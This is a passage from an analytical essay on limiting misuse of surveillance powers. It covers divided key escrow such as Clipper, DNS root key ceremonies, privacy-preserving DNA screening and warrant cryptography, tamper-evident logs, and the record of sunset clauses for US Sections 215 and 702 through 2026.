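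The weakness was in who held the halves of the key and what the holders could do. Before the government published the standard, 213 individuals and 19 industry organisations complained that it left out important details, such as who the holders would be (Federal Register, 1994). The U.S. Department of Justice (1994) then named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division as the holders. Harris (1994), testifying for the Justice Department, pointed out that the Treasury division did not belong to any of the Treasury's law enforcement agencies. But the president was in charge of both departments and the FBI.

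Neither holder could refuse a request that was in proper form. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994), a federal agency sent each holder a certificate giving the authorisation's docket number and end date and the chip's serial number. Each holder then "shall release" its half of the key. The investigating agency could write the certificate itself, and a government lawyer only had to confirm it "as soon thereafter as practicable". The Justice Department would check afterwards that an authorisation existed. If officials broke the procedures, the person they monitored could not use the violation to exclude the evidence.

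Both key holders relied on the same document, so an agent who lied about having a court order would have deceived both at once. Officials saw part of the problem. NIST (1994) told the Senate that a working group was looking at possible holders outside the cabinet departments. It put the cost of the two-holder arrangement at $14 million to set up and about $16 million a year to run.

A different flaw made the front page of the *New York Times*. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep the strong encryption but send a false version of the data the government needed to unlock it. Denning and Smid replied that the trick took about 42 minutes, too long to be useful for phone calls, and that later devices would block it. NIST (1994) maintained that the design had met its basic objective. The flaw hardly matters for political capture, since it helped users evade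 government surveillance and didn't help the government spy on them. It matters more for catastrophe monitoring, because a plotter would have more reason than anyone to use such a trick.

The government was the only major customer for AT&T's Clipper device, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to Blaze's photo caption *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. The chip was defunct by 1996, as EFF notes, although the government kept proposing other forms of escrow until the end of the decade. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed people involved on both sides and concluded that the decisive reason for Clipper's failure was the industry's argument that escrow would hold back the global growth of American technology companies. Only about a fifth of the people they approached agreed to talk,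 so their account may be incomplete.

The fear of capture was part of the public argument, if not the decisive part. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, told the Senate in 1996 that bad people occasionally win elections, and that a government of such people with the wrong technology "could very well be the last government we ever elect". When Denning and Smid wrote, no holder had yet released a working half of a key, so Clipper's history contains no evidence on whether the holders would have refused an improper request.

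### The keys to the internet's root

One divided system that works protects the domain name system, the internet's directory, which turns names into numerical addresses. Since 2010, ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, has used a master key to sign the top level of the directory (the "root") so that computers can tell genuine entries from forged ones. ICANN keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, in California and Virginia.

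Each site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from the internet community in various countries, and at least three must take part before staff can activate the device. Seven other volunteers hold parts of a key to the backups, and it would take five of them to restore that key. The ceremonies take place about four times a year, follow a published script and are streamed live, with auditors present.

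Even this system has been disrupted. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed a ceremony by several days. Two months later the pandemic kept the officers at home, so some of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff, who carried out the ceremony while officers watched remotely. The staff also signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three. ICANN did all this openly and for a good reason, but for one day its staff held keys belonging to the officers who were supposed to check them.

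The ceremonies show that requiring a minimum number of ordinary, scattered people to act together can work for over 15 years. They are a less encouraging model for a monitoring archive, because their key holders have an easier job. Those holders know months in advance what they will sign, and anyone can check the public result. The holders of an archive's key would get urgent requests about secret investigations, and the public could not check their decisions.

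### The security case against built-in access

Fifteen security experts, most of whom had written a critical report on key escrow in 1997, wrote *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) after the American and British governments again asked for access to encrypted messages. Engineers would normally split such a valuable key among several people or keep it offline, but *Keys under doormats* argues that both precautions would be impractical because police want access quickly. The keys would then be kept together and online, where they would attract hostile intelligence services.

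Critics of key escrow have three other main objections. Many services now delete each key immediately after use so that a later theft exposes no old messages, but escrow would require keeping something that can unlock them. Giving thousands of police forces access would make the system more complex, and most security failures begin with complexity. Somebody would also have to decide which governments hold the keys to a message between, say, the United States and China, and whether one or both must agree to open it.

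The best evidence comes from abuses of existing wiretap systems. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, somebody listened to the mobile phones of about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister, by activating the wiretapping functions built into a Vodafone Greece exchange. Vodafone had not bought those functions, which came with a software upgrade, so it lacked the tools to audit their use. The tapping was discovered only when some text messages were not delivered. In Italy, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including judges, journalists and politicians, probably for money.

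In a larger case after the paper, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said in late 2024 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American phone companies. The hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, stole customers' call records, accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. It isn't publicly established that they got in through the wiretap systems, and some of them used ordinary weaknesses in network equipment.

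These cases show that intruders go around the approval process, but not that dividing keys fails, since none of the systems had divided keys. A phone exchange handles calls unencrypted, so someone who can reconfigure it doesn't need a key. Dividing the keys would help only if the data were already encrypted wherever an intruder could reach it.

### Does the objection apply to an archive?

Police reply that a wiretap order is of little use if the message is unreadable. James Comey, then the FBI's director, said he wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules. But in 1992 an FBI unit had wrongly warned that within three years no more than 40 per cent of wiretaps would be intelligible. Blaze found that investigators met encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in one year, and it did not stop them in any of the six. That was before popular messaging apps encrypted everything by default, so the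 figure is weak evidence about today.

The objections in *Keys under doormats* are mostly to giving governments access they would not otherwise have. If a monitoring system already holds a readable archive, encrypting it and dividing the key removes access from the people who now have it. This does not conflict with services deleting their keys, because the agency is encrypting its own copy. Only one agency needs to request access, and the key holders can all be in one country if its citizens trust them. Podchasov's case concerned a duty to weaken everybody's encryption, which a rule like this would not impose.

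Speed is still a problem, though perhaps a smaller one. Clipper's designers aimed to let police decipher calls within two hours of submitting a valid certificate to both holders. That would be too slow to stop someone about to release a pathogen, but fast enough for most searches of old messages. Threshold decryption can be much faster if the holders' computers answer automatically, but human review takes time, so this speed means that no person considers the request. The computers also have to be online, where hackers can attack them.

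More recent research has tried to make misuse visible as well as difficult. In 2021 Matthew Green, who co-wrote *Keys under doormats*, and two colleagues described systems in which investigators could decrypt messages only after adding an entry to a public log, so that people could notice a sudden surge. They found this feasible for messages sent after a warrant was issued, but older messages would require impractical cryptography. In March 2025 NIST, which once held half of each Clipper key, published a revised draft call for threshold schemes, including schemes for decryption. In June 2025 the European Commission promised a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026 but did not say who, if anyone, would hold keys.

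### Justification and compulsion

A threshold scheme ensures that enough holders agree to a request, but not that the request is legitimate. If an official requests an opposition candidate's messages by claiming the candidate is a suspected terrorist, nothing in the encrypted data will show that the claim is false, and holders who see only a certificate will approve the request as readily as Clipper's key holders would have. The holders therefore need to see the reasons for each request and have the right to refuse it. This makes them something like judges, who also depend on what the agency tells them, and they would probably be just as tempted to spend three minutes on each case.

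The key holders have one advantage over an ordinary panel of judges, because the agency cannot bypass them. The FBI's filter searches would have failed on an archive with divided keys unless the FBI had already decrypted the messages. This is a reason to open as few messages as possible at a time, because the key shares don't protect a message already stored in readable form on an analyst's computer.

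Compulsion is the harder problem, because a court or minister may be able to order every holder to cooperate, perhaps in secret. Jarvis and Martin mention that people doubted in the 1990s whether companies acting as key-holders could resist such orders. A government that appoints the holders can also replace them, and the successors will inherit the shares. The 0.1 in the table would then be far too low.

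The obvious defence is to choose key holders who answer to different authorities, such as a court, the legislature's auditor, someone the opposition nominates and perhaps a body abroad. Only a foreign holder is beyond the reach of domestic law, but few governments would let another country block their counter-terrorism searches. If any three of five holders can approve a search, two foreign holders could not block one by themselves, but they also could not stop the other three from approving an improper one.

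Holders can also destroy their shares. If three of the five did so, nobody could read the archive again, not even a government that had just dismissed them. No court or inspector can offer this protection. But destroying the shares could also make evidence of a real plot unreadable, and it would work only if the holders acted before anyone seized them.

Dividing the keys would protect only the messages already in the archive. The government would still control the machines that collect new messages, and it could set them to encrypt the next day's messages with its own key.

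## Can a system be built to reveal only what its purpose needs?

A divided key limits who can open a message, but whoever opens it can read all of it. Cryptographers have also designed systems that answer a single question, such as whether a DNA order contains a dangerous sequence, and hide the data used to answer it. These systems can protect innocent people's data with little overhead, and one of them already screens DNA orders. They do much less to stop the people in charge from changing the question.

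### Structured transparency

Bostrom suggests that structured transparency, which limits each party to the information its task requires, could make a standby surveillance system less dangerous. He also proposes requiring permission from several independent parties before the system could operate. He thinks that with "some fancy cryptographic footwork" there might be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both effective and "somewhat resistant" to other uses, but he leaves open how likely this is in practice. In a note, he adds that people could subvert such a project while building it, that flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation, and that even a sound system might inspire copies without the safeguards.

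Nielsen hopes for something similar, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". Such surveillance would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He doesn't mean a mathematical proof, since the guarantee would concern the real world. He leaves the design for later.

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, split the idea into five parts. A secret ballot illustrates all of them:

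- Input privacy means that people can process information without seeing it. Officials count the votes without knowing who cast which.
- Output privacy means that nobody can work back from the result to the inputs. A city's totals hide each person's vote, but the total for a polling station with one voter would not.
- Input verification lets people check where the information came from. Clerks compare each voter with the register.
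- Output verification lets people check the processing. Rival parties watch the count and can ask for another.
- Flow governance settles who can change the arrangement. If two parties each hold a key to the ballot box, neither can open it early.

A sniffer dog protects privacy in two ways, because the handler never sees inside the bag and learns only whether the dog reacted. Verification is harder because the dog can't explain its reaction. Whoever trained the dog also chose what it would look for.

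Ordinary ways of sharing information have three weaknesses, according to Trask and colleagues. A recipient can reuse a copy for any purpose. Useful facts come bundled with others, so a video that shows whether a suspect was in a shop also shows the other customers. An overseer who checks for misuse has to see the data, and then someone has to watch the overseer. Cryptography can help with the second and third problems, for example by letting an overseer run a test on data she cannot read, but there is no complete solution to copying. Trask and colleagues also warn that these tools can serve any purpose, so the designer has to ask for whom the flow of information is ideal.

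### Comparing DNA orders with a hidden list

A company that makes DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, but orders can contain trade secrets, and parts of the list might help an attacker. SecureDNA, a free system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, compares the two without exposing either. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, which uses a threshold scheme invented by Shamir.

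1. The provider's software cuts the order into short pieces and turns each piece into a number.
2. It disguises the number with a random one and sends the result to several key servers, each of which holds one share of a secret key.
3. Each server applies its share and sends back the answer. The software combines the answers and removes the disguise, leaving a "keyed hash", a code that is always the same for the same piece.
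4. The software sends the hashes to a database that contains only the hashes of hazardous pieces. The reply is an acceptance, an alert or a denial.

The numbers from the earlier example of threshold decryption show how the disguise works. The key is 7, the first two shares are 10 and 2, and the results are remainders after division by 23. Suppose that a piece of DNA becomes the number 4 and the software picks 3 at random. The software calculates 4³, which is 64, and sends the remainder, 18. The servers can't tell what the piece was, because a suitable random number could have turned any piece into 18.

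The first server raises 18 to the power of 10 and gets 9, and the second raises it to the power of 2 and gets 2. Squaring the first answer and dividing by the second gives 6. The software then raises 6 to the power of 4, which cancels the random 3 because 3 × 4 leaves 1 when divided by 11. The result is 8, the remainder of 4⁷, which is the keyed hash. No server saw the 4, and nobody reassembled the key, 7.

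The key is needed because the pieces are short. With an ordinary hash, somebody could hash a huge number of possible pieces and look for matches. Here every attempt has to go through the servers, which limit the number of requests.

| Party | What it holds | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| DNA provider | The readable order | Whether any piece matches |
| Each key server | One share of the key | How many pieces the provider sent, and when |
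| Database operator | Hashes of the hazards | The length of the order, any matches, and possibly whether two orders share a piece |
| Curator | The readable hazard list | Nothing about orders |

The developers tested the system on more than 67 million base pairs (DNA letters) that providers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have refused 0.41 per cent of the sequences. The developers defined a false alarm as a match without a biological reason, and they counted none because every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. But these were real orders, presumably from legitimate laboratories, so nearly all the refusals would have affected innocent customers.

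For such customers, a biosafety officer can sign an electronic exemption for particular hazards. The developers expect fewer than 100 first refusals a day worldwide, which people could easily review. The earlier example's detector, which watched a whole population, produced 300,000 flags in a single run.

The prototype could screen 10 billion base pairs a year for about $8,000. Its developers estimated that $50,000 of hardware would let the central servers handle all the world's DNA synthesis for five years.

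It is harder to say how widely providers use the system. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists it among screening tools. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening of any kind. Baum and colleagues estimate that members of an industry consortium voluntarily screen about 80 per cent of global synthesis. Both can be true if a few large companies make most of the DNA, but an attacker needs only one company that does not screen.

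### What an independent audit found

The cryptographers proved that their abstract method was secure. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, examined the software itself. The written descriptions were so incomplete that the researchers had to work out the protocols partly from about 64,000 lines of code. They found that the servers could not reliably verify which provider they were communicating with. They rated this weakness as low risk, and version 1.1.0 of the software fixed it.

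The audit also describes who controls the system, which matters more for capture. The SecureDNA Foundation generates the secret key before it is divided, issues the certificates that identify every participant, and releases the software. The key servers therefore protect the data only if the Foundation kept no copy of the key. In the 2024 prototype, all three key servers ran on Amazon's cloud, and this kind of common control makes extra key holders much less useful.

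Some of the monitoring software is also private. The team told the auditors that it relied heavily on this software to detect abuse, which the system's public description had not mentioned.

### Finding one phone among 150,000

Intersection warrants use similar cryptography to look for a person. According to HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?*, two men known as the High Country Bandits robbed 16 rural banks in Arizona and Colorado. The FBI obtained lists of all the phones that had been near three of the banks when they were robbed, about 150,000 numbers. Only one number was on all three lists, and it belonged to one of the robbers. But the FBI also had everyone else's numbers, and no public procedure governed what it did with them.

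*Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) describes a way for agencies to find the one phone number they need without seeing the others. They work from a store of numbers encrypted with the public keys of several agencies, so no single agency can read them. The encryption is randomized, so the same number looks different each time it appears.

1. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a temporary layer of another kind, which always turns the same number into the same code.
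2. When all the agencies have done this, the numbers are still unreadable, but a phone that was near all three banks has the same code on all three lists.
3. The agencies count the matching codes. If there are too many, any agency can stop the process by deleting its temporary key.
4. Otherwise they remove the temporary layers from the matching codes only, and read those numbers.

The agencies learn the length of each list, the number of matches and the matching phone numbers. The phone companies still have readable records of everybody, since the protocol limits only what the agencies learn.

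The 2014 version took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 entries. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, cut this to 10.5 minutes with parallel processing and better hardware. Either would have been fast enough for a bank robbery investigation. They also built a version for tracing contacts. In under two minutes, it collected 27,000 encrypted phone numbers within three calls of a suspect. The agencies could then compare that set with another and read only the numbers in both.

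The researchers combine the cryptography with a legal rule they call the openness principle. Any process that uses private information about people who are not targets must be public and unclassified, although the details of a particular investigation can stay secret. The NSA's bulk phone records programme would have broken this rule, because the government kept it secret until the Snowden leak.

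The mathematics works equally well for three opposition rallies, and the phones present at all three probably belong to the party's most committed supporters. The other agencies that hold keys could notice the locations and refuse to cooperate, but dividing the keys may offer little protection if one president appoints the heads of all the agencies.

### Warrants that leave a public trace

Secret warrants also raise the question of whether the public can check that officials obeyed an order without learning whom it concerned. Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh proposed one answer in *Secure Protocols for Accountable Warrant Execution* (2014). In their design, a phone company encrypts its customers' records under labels, such as a customer and a date. An investigator with a judge's order must get several separate authorities to help produce the key for the relevant label. The key decrypts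 only the records under that label, and an auditor can later compare the keys with the orders.

Jonathan Frankle and colleagues designed a system for American courts in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018) that uses "commitments", which work like sealed envelopes on a public noticeboard. To make one, a judge combines the text of an order with a long random number and publishes a hash of the two. Nobody can work out the order from the hash, and the judge can't substitute another order later, because its hash would be different.

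The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The judge issues a secret order and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The investigators send their demand to a phone or internet company and publish a commitment to the demand. They add a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces anyone that the demand fits the order without revealing either.
3. The company publishes a commitment to its response.
4. The courts calculate national totals together, using a method that hides each court's own figures from the others.
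5. When the judge unseals the order, anyone can check it against the original commitment.

With this method, the public learns how many orders there are and whether demands are consistent with them, but not who the targets are. Tests suggested that the method could handle the federal courts' caseload. It would have made some of the FBI's errors harder to hide, but it can't show that the facts in an application are true, so the judges who approved the surveillance of Carter Page could have published flawless commitments to all four orders despite the errors in the applications.

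These steps do not physically stop an investigator from going to the company without an order. The public-log design by Matthew Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer is stricter, because decryption fails without a log entry.

### How a log can show tampering

A public log is useful only if its keeper cannot rewrite it undetected. Tamper-evident logs usually ensure this with a Merkle tree. The keeper hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root, so outsiders who have saved an old root can detect the change.

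Suppose a log has eight entries and someone wants proof that it includes the third. The keeper supplies three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The checker hashes entry 3, combines the result with these three in order, and compares the final hash with the published root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) needs only 20 hashes, which usually take up 640 bytes. The checker doesn't need to see any of the other entries.

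A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. The keeper could still show one log to an inspector and another to the public, so the people who check it need to compare the roots they were given. Browsers already rely on public logs like this to help expose forged website certificates, so the method works on a large scale.

But a log cannot show what nobody entered in it. The FBI did not count its filter searches as queries, so a tamper-evident log of queries would have omitted them without showing any sign of tampering.

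### Who chooses the target?

Whoever controls the hazard list decides what SecureDNA finds. With DNA, the danger is modest. Someone who took over the list could obstruct a laboratory or watch for orders of a rival company's product, but would learn little about political opponents. The same technique would be much more dangerous if applied to private messages, because a government could replace phrases about nerve agents with a protest slogan and the cryptography would still protect the list.

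In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos bound for its cloud storage with a list of known child abuse images. Apple's reviewers would see nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Critics said governments would demand that Apple add other images. Apple promised to refuse, and said it would use only entries that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had submitted independently. It postponed the plan within weeks and abandoned it in 2022. The two-country rule is still a good idea for other lists, because a government would need foreign help to add a target.

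Secrecy makes a hazard list harder to check. Baum and colleagues write that by design no one knows the full readable list, although the audit describes a curator who does. A list that nobody can read would be more vulnerable to political capture, since nobody could notice an improper entry. The developers did not publish the code that generates the hazard database. Outsiders could test for suspected entries by submitting queries, but the limits that stop an attacker from reconstructing the list would also slow this testing.

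Most of SecureDNA's list may not need to be secret. In 2024 every entry was a publicly known hazard, and many came from official export-control lists. The team told Sherman and colleagues that secrecy matters mainly for the few newly discovered hazards that are not yet widely known. The Foundation could therefore publish the rest and let cleared inspectors from several countries examine the secret entries. It could also put a cryptographic commitment to each version of the list in a tamper-evident log. An inspector could then prove that somebody had added an improper entry, even if it had since been removed.

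An update could also make the provider's program send orders to the Foundation in readable form, and the published security proofs would no longer apply to the program. Open source code helps only if users can confirm that the program they are running was built from that code. A log of every official release would at least make it harder to send a special version to one customer.

All these designs also work only if there is no easier way to get the data. A government that finds intersection warrants inconvenient can order phone companies to hand over readable lists, as the FBI did in the bandits' case, and the encrypted system will contain no record of the order. Companies could provide a check from outside the government by refusing any demand that had no matching entry in the public log, but they would need a law that protected them when they refused.

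## Do sunset clauses end monitoring powers?

A sunset clause can end a monitoring power without proof of abuse, because the power lapses if the legislature does nothing. Sunset clauses have had mixed results in the United States since 2001. Congress let one important power, Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, lapse in 2020 and has not restored it. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the agencies are still collecting under a court approval that lasts until March 2027.

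### How a deadline moves the burden

Critics of a permanent law have to pass another law to repeal it. A president who wants to keep the power can veto the repeal, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which means 67 of the 100 senators. When a law is about to expire, its supporters have to pass a renewal. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can end the power by blocking the renewal.

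The difference between 67 and 41 matters most in a case of capture, because the person misusing the power may also hold the veto. It matters much less if his party has large majorities in both chambers and does what he wants.

### Ways around the deadline

Legislators can renew a power without much debate. Control orders let British ministers impose curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects, and from 2006 Parliament had to renew them every year. Members could accept or reject each renewal but not amend it, and they accepted every one until a new government replaced the system in 2011. In April 2026 US House leaders likewise brought Section 702 up for renewal under a rule that blocked a vote on requiring warrants, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026).

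Legislators can extend a monitoring power by attaching its renewal to a bill that has to pass. Congress extended Section 215 in a defence spending bill in 2009 and in a stopgap funding bill in 2019, and it extended Section 702 in the defence policy bill of 2023. A member who wants to vote against the surveillance must then vote against the whole bill, including soldiers' pay or the money that keeps the government open.

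Some expiry clauses exempt current investigations, as Section 215's does, or let existing court orders continue, as Section 702's does. Congress can also remove the end date. The USA PATRIOT Act set an end date for 16 surveillance provisions in 2001, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

### Section 215

Section 215, the legal basis for the bulk collection of phone records, was one of the two provisions that kept an end date. Congress renewed it several times with little change. In May 2011 Congress extended it by four years, so close to the deadline that President Obama, who was in France, had a machine sign the bill.

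The next deadline, 1 June 2015, came two years after the Snowden leaks and a few weeks after an appeals court ruled the bulk programme unlawful. The leaks and the ruling had made reform possible, and the deadline forced a vote. Senator Rand Paul blocked even a short extension, and the power lapsed for about two days before Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies.

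In 2020 the House voted to renew Section 215 in March, and the Senate passed a different version in May by 80 votes to 16. A Senate amendment to require warrants for web browsing records fell one vote short of the 60 it needed. President Trump, still angry about the surveillance of Carter Page, then threatened a veto, and the House dropped the bill. Section 215 reverted to a much narrower version from before 2001, which covers records from businesses such as hotels and car rental firms.

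The FBI may still use the expired version for investigations or offences that began before the deadline. Investigations of terrorist groups and foreign spy services can stay open for many years, so this exception is large. The lapse also affected the agencies less than it might have, because the NSA had already shut down the smaller phone records programme that replaced bulk collection. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that this programme had cost $100 million and given the FBI unique information only twice.

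### Britain's emergency retention law

Britain passed the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act in four days in July 2014, after the EU's Court of Justice struck down the data retention directive. Ministers said companies might otherwise start deleting their records. To make up for the haste, Parliament had the act expire at the end of 2016 and required a review by David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation.

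Anderson's report, *A Question of Trust* (2015), recommended a single new law with judges approving warrants. Parliament spent much of 2016 debating the Investigatory Powers Act, which introduced the double lock but also extended retention to records of the websites and services people connect to. The old act expired on schedule, but the retention power continued in a broader form, with better supervision.

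### Section 702 in 2026

Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024 for only two years, a concession to Republicans who wanted another chance to change it. At the time Trump was urging Congress to "KILL FISA". By March 2026 he was in charge of the agencies that use Section 702 and wanted an 18-month extension without changes, as Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) points out.

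The deadline was 20 April. In the early hours of 17 April, more than a dozen House Republicans blocked a five-year renewal, and about 20 then joined most Democrats to defeat an 18-month one. A little after 2 a.m. the House passed a ten-day extension instead. On 29 April it passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats for and 22 Republicans against, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). To win over his own party, the Speaker had added an unrelated ban on a digital dollar, which the Senate's Republican leader had already called unacceptable. Congress then passed another short extension, usually described as 45 days, to 12 June. On 5 June a Senate motion to take up the House bill failed by 47 votes to 52.

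Late that spring Trump also chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator and political loyalist, as acting director of national intelligence, a post in which he would help write the rules for searching Section 702 data. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support for renewal collapsed. The House rejected even a three-week extension, 198 to 218. The pseudonymous blogger Locke Step writes in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that House Democrats wanted Pulte withdrawn first, while 19 Republicans voted no because the bill did not require warrants. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

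By 14 June Trump had nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as the permanent director (Rice, 2026, *Key Surveillance Tool Will Be Used Despite Lack of Action in Congress*). Senators hoped this would clear the way for renewal. But when Clayton had his hearing in July, lawmakers seemed to be in no rush, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

They could wait because collection had continued under the court's approval from March, and companies still had to obey the directives they had already received, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. Before the lapse, some phone companies had indicated they might stop taking part for fear of lawsuits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). But the law still protects them from liability, and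 the court can hold a company in contempt if it refuses. In a similar case in 2008, a company resisted a directive issued under Section 702's expired predecessor, and the FISA court ruled that the directive was still binding.

In November Clayton, by then in office, testified that the lapse had not caused a substantial fall in the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone, which cites The Intercept. He was asking Congress to renew the law, so he had no reason to play down the damage. But his testimony covers only five months, during which the old orders still applied in full, so it provides little evidence of what would happen after they expire on 17 March 2027.

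The annual defence bill had not renewed Section 702 as of 4 December 2026, though the administration and some members of both parties want to attach a renewal to it. Neither chamber's version contained one in late October. On 30 November, Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026) described renewal only as possible, and on 3 December The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) listed the defence bill as pending. The bill might fail for the first time in decades because of disagreements over the war in Iran and its cost, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

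### How often does a deadline change anything?

The two American powers have had a combined 18 deadlines. The table sorts the deadlines by what Congress did. The 2015 lapse counts as a renewal with amendments because it lasted only two days.

| Power | Deadlines | Extended by under four months | Renewed for longer, almost unchanged | Renewed with amendments | Lapsed without renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
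| Section 215, 2005–2020 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Section 702, 2012–2026 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 18 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

At 2 of 18 deadlines, Congress let a power lapse and has not restored it since. Half the deadlines produced only a short extension that postponed the decision. Of the nine deadlines at which Congress did decide, four led to amendments and two to the lapses. Deadlines look more useful when the short extensions are excluded, although an amendment can also widen a power. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the 2024 renewal did this by compelling more kinds of company to help.

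Two heavily contested powers aren't enough to estimate how often sunset clauses end monitoring powers in general. The legal scholar Emily Berman argued in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) that sunset clauses in counterterrorism laws had largely failed to produce serious reconsideration. She wrote before either lapse of Section 215, so her evidence came from that provision's least eventful years.

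### Does state power ratchet upward?

Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) makes the classic argument for expecting renewals. Higgs found that the US government grew during the world wars and the Depression, then shrank afterwards but stayed larger than it would have been without them. He argued that officials hide the cost of emergency measures by giving orders instead of raising taxes, and that people get used to the new arrangements, so the government is already larger when the next crisis begins.

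In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the ratchet argument that each emergency permanently reduces civil liberties. They think that nobody has described a convincing mechanism for this, and that governments have usually lifted wartime restrictions once the danger passed. If the ratchet existed, Americans should have far less liberty now than in the nineteenth century, yet protection for political speech is much stronger. They add that a power may outlast a crisis because it turned out to be useful.

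Section 215 is good evidence for Posner and Vermeule's view, since Congress ended bulk collection and the statute later reverted to its older, narrower form. But the first change took 14 years and the second nearly 19, and they depended on a leak and a president's personal grievance. The 14 provisions that Congress made permanent fit Higgs's view better, as does Britain's broader retention law.

Sunset clauses work well against the kind of ratchet in which a power survives because nobody gets around to repealing it, but they do less against the kind Higgs thought most important, in which legislators grow used to a power and vote to keep it.

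### Leverage and real expiry

So far, these clauses have been useful mostly because they give legislators leverage. House Intelligence Committee Democrats count more than 50 reforms in the 2024 renewal. In 2026 Democrats used the deadline to resist putting a loyalist in charge of intelligence, which is close to the purpose of a safeguard against capture. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, wants a renewal before his party takes over Congress in January because, as he told The Hill, it would be "a very different 702" afterwards. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, cites this as evidence that supporters fear the new majority.

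A sunset clause provides leverage only if the threat to end the power is believable. Section 702's orders stayed in force for nine months after the statute expired in June, so its supporters lost little at that point and had less reason to bargain over the summer. A shorter transition, such as 60 or 90 days, would strengthen the threat and still give the agencies time to wind down operations.

Ending Section 702 surveillance would have drawbacks. Once the current orders expire, the government would generally need an individual order from the FISA court for surveillance it now conducts under Section 702. The program had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, about 200 times the 1,752 applications the court received in 2016. Many targets would not meet the stricter standard for an individual order. The government might also conduct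 surveillance without court approval. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to prepare an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. If the president signed one, the sunset would have ended court oversight but not the surveillance, so an expiry clause should also forbid substitutes.

Agencies may keep stored data after their power to collect it ends. The repeal of Section 702 does not require anyone to delete the messages already collected. The NSA may generally keep unreviewed messages for five years after the certification that covered them expires, so it could keep those collected under the current certification until 2032. When bulk collection of phone records ended in November 2015, analysts immediately lost access to the old records, but the NSA had to preserve them as evidence in lawsuits against the programme.

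The equipment also remains unless somebody removes it. Even unused wiretapping functions are a risk, as the Vodafone Greece case showed. A government that lets a law expire but keeps the cable taps and software could resume collection within days. A clause meant to end a monitoring system would therefore need deadlines for deleting the data and dismantling the equipment, and an inspector with access to both to confirm that the agency had met them.

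## How much can the public learn from transparency reports and warrant canaries under gag orders?

Legislators deciding whether to renew a monitoring power need to know how officials use it, and so do voters. Governments and companies publish figures that show roughly how large a programme is and whether it is growing, though American law limits how exact a company's figures can be. The figures almost never show who the targets are, which matters most to anyone worried about political capture.

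### What the reports contain

The fullest official figures come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) is the thirteenth in a series that began in 2014, a year after the Snowden leaks. For several FISA powers, it gives the number of court orders, the estimated number of targets, and the number of phone numbers and email addresses the agencies obtained.

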